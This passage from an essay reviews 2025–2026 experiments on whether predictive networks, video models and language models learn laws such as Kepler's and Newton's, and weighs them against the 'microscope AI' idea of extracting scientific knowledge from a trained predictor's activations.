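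A network that has learned only Kepler's laws could be enough for someone trying to find Newton's law by inspecting its activations. If a probe could read each planet's period and semi-major axis from the activations, the values would show Kepler's third law. Combining that law with Huygens's formula for circular motion gives the inverse square, as it did for Newton, even though the network would still fail the force test. But one could also get both values by fitting ellipses to the recorded positions, without any network. Inspecting the activations is worth the trouble only if the network has found a useful quantity that people had not thought of measuring.

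Finding a law from a quantity read out of a network is a separate difficulty. Internò and colleagues read fairly accurate forces from a frozen orbit network, but symbolic regression still added sines to the inverse-square term. They could dismiss the sines as noise because they already knew the law. A researcher studying an unknown force would have had no reason to keep the inverse-square term and drop the sines.

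The experiments don't bear on the safety argument, since none of them tests whether a predictor remains only a predictor. They also aren't evidence against microscope AI when the obstacle is the data, because interpretability tools can't recover a light planet's mass from a network whose training data contained no trace of it.

### Knowing what to look for

Both orbit papers acknowledge that their methods need a hypothesis to test. In *From Kepler to Newton*, the probes looked for the planet's distance r, the direction and size of the force, and r², 1/r, 1/r² and 1/r³. Only someone who already suspected a power law of distance would choose that list. The last four quantities are smooth functions of the same distance, so probes for several of them could score well at once, and the scores alone would not show which one governs the motion.

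One way round this is to search for a property that many laws share. Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, looked for any quantity that stays constant during a motion. Bao trained DreamerV3, a video-prediction network with 13.5 million parameters, on 204 short clips of a frictionless pendulum, without giving it any angles, speeds or energies.

Bao then took the 12 directions in which the network's internal state varied most and formed all 1,819 products of up to four of these coordinates. A candidate quantity C is a weighted sum of the products, and it gets the score

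score = average variance of C within one swing / total variance of C

A score of 0 means C never changes during a swing but differs from one swing to another. The angle of the pendulum would score close to 1. Finding the weights with the lowest score is a standard linear algebra problem that needs no physical labels. Bao compared the result with the pendulum's energy only afterwards, and the correlation was between 0.967 and 0.975 in three separately trained networks.

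Bao's controls are the most useful part for the orbit case. In six untrained networks, the same search found quantities with correlations from 0.17 to 0.91, so a fairly high correlation is weak evidence on its own. Training made the result consistent across networks. When Bao trained networks on a pendulum with friction, which conserves no such quantity, the correlation dropped below 0.1. Bao also tested whether the networks depended on the quantity, by adjusting their internal state at every step of a 50-step prediction to move the quantity back towards its initial value. The adjustment lowered the error by about 3% in all three networks, while random constraints of the same form usually raised it, by a median of 54%. But in one network, three of the 20 random constraints lowered the error more than the recovered constraint did.

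The method would be difficult to apply to orbits. A frictionless pendulum has essentially one conserved quantity, its energy, and even there Bao needed a second criterion to distinguish the energy from its square, which is also constant. A planet in a fixed plane has three: its energy, its angular momentum and the direction of its closest approach. The mass of its star is constant too. Any combination of these is also constant, so the search would probably return a mixture that a person would have to separate. The constants also describe one particular ellipse, so they give Kepler's description of the orbit and not the force.

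### Kepler's third law from a network's activations

Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Anything*, come closest to extracting a law of planetary motion from a network. They used a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a kind of network that predicts an internal summary of missing or future data instead of the data themselves. They split this summary into several parts, roughly at right angles to one another, each with its own predictor. They trained the network on simulated orbits, extracted frequencies from its internal summary and compared them with the semi-major axes.

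When GM is 1, Kepler's third law gives T = 2πa^(3/2), so the number of orbits per unit of time is

f = 1/T = a^(−3/2) / 2π

On logarithmic scales this is a straight line with a slope of −1.5. A line fitted to the researchers' points had a slope of −1.4991 and an R² of 0.99999999. Over a tenfold range of distances, the difference between the two slopes changes the period by only 0.2%.

The researchers made several choices that someone without Kepler's law would have had to guess:

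- They gave the network velocities as well as positions, which together determine the orbit if the star's mass is known.
- They compared all the orbits with a single line, which works only if every star has the same mass.
- They looked for frequencies in the activations, and not for some other feature.
- They paired each frequency with the semi-major axis, and not with, say, the closest distance to the star.
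- They fitted a power law and checked it against the known exponent.

They also analysed only one training run.

A more serious problem is that the result may not depend on training. A planet on a fixed ellipse returns to the same position and velocity after each period, so anything calculated from its current position and velocity repeats with the same period. This includes every activation of an untrained network that encodes one moment at a time. Even a frequency analysis of the planet's x-coordinate would give a slope of about −1.5. The slope would be evidence of learning if the frequencies came from orbits that the network had generated, but the researchers' short description of the method mentions only encoded trajectories and a spectral analysis. They report no comparison with an untrained network.

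Cui and colleagues call the orbit result a diagnostic and write that orthogonal factors do not by themselves establish causal mechanisms. In *Orthogonal JEPA*, which describes the method's forerunner, Cui, Heng and Ouyang (2026) similarly warn that interpreting the parts takes extra probes or test cases with known answers.

*JEPA-Anything* also reports a medical result that is closer to the goal of microscope AI. An analysis of the network's internal parts suggested a cancer treatment that combines IL-18, a protein that stimulates immune cells, with a blockade of the enzyme CD73. In tests on three miniature tumours grown from patients' cells and three tumour fragments, the combination killed more tumour cells than the other conditions tried. Experiments on cell cultures and mice also supported it. The researchers could check the suggestion in the laboratory without knowing the answer in advance.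 But the paper explains little about how the analysis led to this combination, so it is hard to separate the network's contribution from the biologists'. The result is also a candidate treatment, not a general law.

### A network with a place for the force

The strongest case of a network yielding the law of gravity is the graph neural network in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, by Pablo Lemos and colleagues. The network represents each body as a node and each pair of bodies as a link. It works as follows:

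1. For each pair, a small neural network turns the relative position and the two masses into an arrow. The masses start as unknowns that training adjusts.
2. The design treats the arrow as a force. One body gets the arrow and the other gets its exact opposite, which is Newton's third law of motion.
3. For each body, the program adds up the arrows from all its links and divides by the body's mass to get an acceleration, which is Newton's second law.
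4. Training changes the small network and the masses until the accelerations match those in the recorded motions.
5. Symbolic regression then looks for a formula for the arrows.

The design also guarantees that the result doesn't change when the whole solar system is moved or rotated. With these constraints, the network only had to learn how the force depends on masses and distance, and the formula search returned Newton's law of gravitation.

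The researchers avoided the main difficulty of microscope AI because they knew where in the network to look. The program can produce an acceleration only from the arrow, so the arrow has to act as a force. A plain transformer doesn't require any activation to do this, so someone must first find out whether any does.

Building in the laws of motion gives the network the same starting point as Newton, who stated them as axioms before deriving the law of gravity from the planets' orbits. But Newton also had to write the axioms, and for cells or weather-like systems with many unknown interactions, researchers often have no equally reliable framework to build in. The approach therefore works best for subjects that people already partly understand. Vafa and colleagues, who cite this work, call building in such domain-specific assumptions a promising way to improve their own kind of model.

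### Force laws in video models

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, tested whether video generators learn a force law without being given it in training. They filmed simulated lamps hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake, then used 5,206 clips to adapt six existing video models to this scene. They trained the models only to match the clips.

A hanging lamp is a pendulum, and gravity pulls it back towards the vertical with a force proportional to sin θ, where θ is its angle from the vertical. For small swings sin θ is nearly equal to θ, and the period hardly depends on the size of the swing. In wide swings sin θ is noticeably smaller than θ, so the pull is weaker than a linear law would predict and each swing takes longer. The period is 7.1% longer when the lamp swings out to 60 degrees than when it swings out to 10 degrees, and a model that had learned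 only the linear law would miss this difference.

The training clips contained little evidence of the effect, because most swings were small. It accounted for 0.74% of the lamp's squared displacement, so a model could ignore it and lose little accuracy. A model can easily ignore the pull of gravity in weekly orbit data for a similar reason. Yet when the researchers released the lamp from various angles without any shaking, five of the six models lengthened the period roughly as they should. When the researchers halved, swapped or stopped the shaking after six seconds, the best model, Wan, accurately followed 60 of the 63 altered cases, and the worst, SANA, followed 27.

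The five models passed the release test when they first received two seconds of a true swing, but from a single still frame only Wan passed, in three of four random samplings. The Hunyuan model, for example, produced a normal swing from the two seconds of history but left the lamp hanging motionless at 60 degrees when it started from the still frame. A model can therefore follow a law in one test and show no sign of having learned it in another that differs only in the starting information. This is also a reason for caution about the orbit transformer's failure on force, which came after a particular kind of fine-tuning.

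The two results don't contradict each other, because they concern different abilities. Li and colleagues count a law as learned when the motion obeys it in new cases, "whatever its form inside the model". The orbit transformer would also pass a test like that, since it predicted solar systems it had never seen. It failed when it had to output force instead, and no one tested whether the video models could do that. Li and colleagues derived every test from the known equation, and a model passed if its motion was closer to the true law than to the simpler approximation. Using the video models as a microscope would require extracting the equation from them, which nobody has done.

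### Language models that reason over the data

Another way to find a law is to give the observations to a model that can reason in words and formulas. Its answer is a statement that people can check without interpreting the model's activations.

Vafa and colleagues took this route in their small 2025 test of o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They couldn't fine-tune these proprietary models, and the full inductive bias probe would have cost too much, so they put the positions and a few force sizes into a prompt and asked for all the force sizes. The prompt told the model that it was a physics expert and that the planet orbits a sun at the origin, but it labelled the forces only as "outcomes".

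The models had to recognise that the force falls with the square of the distance, fit one constant for each system, and apply the formula to every row. In the sample prompt, the planet's distance shrinks by about 5% over the sequence, and the coordinates are rounded to 0.01 AU. Two force labels near opposite ends would therefore determine the exponent to within about 1%, but two neighbouring labels would not. Between the two labels shown near the start of the prompt, the force rises by 0.057%, while applying the inverse-square law to the rounded coordinates gives a rise of 0.008%.

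Symbolic regression on the models' mostly poor predictions gave simpler formulas than it did for the fine-tuned transformer. The researchers think differences in the set-up, such as the smaller number of systems, may explain this.

All three models came out in the first half of 2025, and the test used five systems and one form of prompt. The required answer was a list of 450 numbers, and the prompt didn't mention running code. A model could have identified the law and still made arithmetic mistakes in hundreds of calculations, so the test is weak evidence about whether those models could identify the law, and weaker evidence about later models.

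Asking for a law in familiar astronomical terms has the opposite problem, since every language model has been trained on text about Newton. In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, Panchekha tried to avoid this by disguising the data. Panchekha simulated an Earth and a Mars orbiting a star for 30 years, calculated where the star, the other planet and a fixed pole star would appear in the sky each day, and rounded the angles to a thousandth of a degree. This gave a table of about 15,000 unlabeled observations. Panchekha told ChatGPT Pro that the table contained readings from a "nanocircuit" experiment and hinted that the underlying model was simple and almost geometrical.

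ChatGPT Pro worked for 67 minutes. It soon guessed that the columns held angles, and it found that one signal repeated every 2.1 time units, which is about how long the simulated Earth takes to line up again with Mars and the star. It then described the data with more and more circles, and at one point reached the equivalent of a planet circling a sun that itself circles the observer. It never replaced the circles with ellipses, and its final summary called the system a rotating ray with a "breathing" orbit. When Panchekha revealed that the answer involved two ellipses, ChatGPT spent another 41 minutes on the data and agreed that they explained it better.

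The data did contain evidence against circles. The error that made Kepler give up the off-centre circle for Mars was about 130 times the rounding in Panchekha's table. But Kepler knew that the points were planets and that their angles lay on a sphere. Panchekha admits that hiding these facts may have made the task too hard. The experiment was also a single run with one prompt, and it tested for Kepler's ellipses, not for a force law.

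### Can a language model invent an axiom?

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, argues that more of the same training will not be enough for discoveries of this kind. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction draws consequences from premises, induction generalises from many cases, and abduction proposes a new explanation for a surprising fact. The argument runs through Einstein's general theory of relativity:

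1. A theory's axioms are premises, so deduction can't produce them.
2. Induction needs plenty of data, and the only known anomaly in Newton's gravity was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit.
3. Einstein must therefore have reached the axioms by abduction, with the help of thought experiments about physical sensations.
4. Language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but they have no mechanism for abduction.

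Zahavy accepts that a language model could probably have derived the theory's consequences from Einstein's assumptions. The missing step is finding those assumptions, and Zahavy suggests that models that simulate the physical world consistently could provide the experience needed to do so.

The orbit case fits this argument badly. The transformer was trained on about 55 million orbits, so it did not fail for lack of data. It was not trained on physics texts and could not state a hypothesis, so its failure isn't evidence about language models. Zahavy's remedy is a predictor that simulates the world well, but the transformer simulated orbits very well without learning a law that anyone could use. Zahavy does call translating a simulation into axioms the critical bottleneck, and the orbit experiments are a small example of how hard that is.

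The last step of the argument is weak, because predicting text doesn't rule out proposing explanations. A system that can produce many hypotheses and work out what each one implies can reject those that don't fit, which amounts to abduction by trial and error. In Panchekha's trial, for example, ChatGPT Pro suggested that the data in a puzzling table might be the corners of a moving rigid triangle, then points on several circles, then a sum of two circles. It didn't find the right explanation or recognise that these were wrong. Zahavy could reply that these were all familiar shapes, whereas Einstein changed what the word "time" meant. The disagreement is then about whether such a leap differs in kind from an ordinary search through hypotheses, and the example of relativity can't settle it.

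Recent results in physics and mathematics have narrowed the gap. One concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. As Anthropic (2026) describes the work, physicists had calculated certain amplitudes by hand for small numbers of gluons. Amplitudes determine how likely a process is, and the expressions for them grew enormously with each added particle. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro simplified the expressions, found a pattern and conjectured one formula for any number of gluons. Another version of the model then derived the formula independently and proved it in about 12 hours. In Zahavy's terms this is induction followed by deduction, so it doesn't refute the argument. But going from a list of worked cases to a short general formula is very close to what Kepler did, and the orbit transformer produced no comparable formula.

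In May 2026 an AI system disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had stood for about 80 years. *Can AI achieve an “Einstein-style” scientific breakthrough?* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on a report in *Nature*, quotes Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the four researchers behind the 2025 orbit experiment, on the disproof. He calls it real conceptual progress because the system introduced some new, small-scale abstractions instead of merely trying every possibility, but he adds that it still combined ideas already in the mathematical literature.

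A more direct test is to train a language model only on old texts and see whether it makes the discoveries that followed. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a cut-off of 1911, four years before general relativity. Zhang describes two early attempts at such models. Michael Hla trained one on texts from before 1900 and gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. It once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon, but it mostly imitated the language of old physics without following the reasoning. Nick Levine and colleagues used a 1930 cut-off, but misdated documents slipped into the training data, so their model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Independent researchers built both models, so the models' failures don't show what a much larger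 model with the same cut-off could do.

Reasoning systems have an advantage over microscope AI because they can request new data, while a predictor trained on a fixed set of recordings is limited to what they contain. Zhang reports that some teams are building systems in which an AI plans experiments, robots carry them out, and the AI revises its hypotheses. Such a system could request an observation that distinguishes two laws, like the release from rest in Yuan and Liu's example, or measurements of the planets' pull on one another to find their masses. But a system that plans experiments chooses its outputs for their effects, so it is an agent, and microscope AI was meant to make agents unnecessary.
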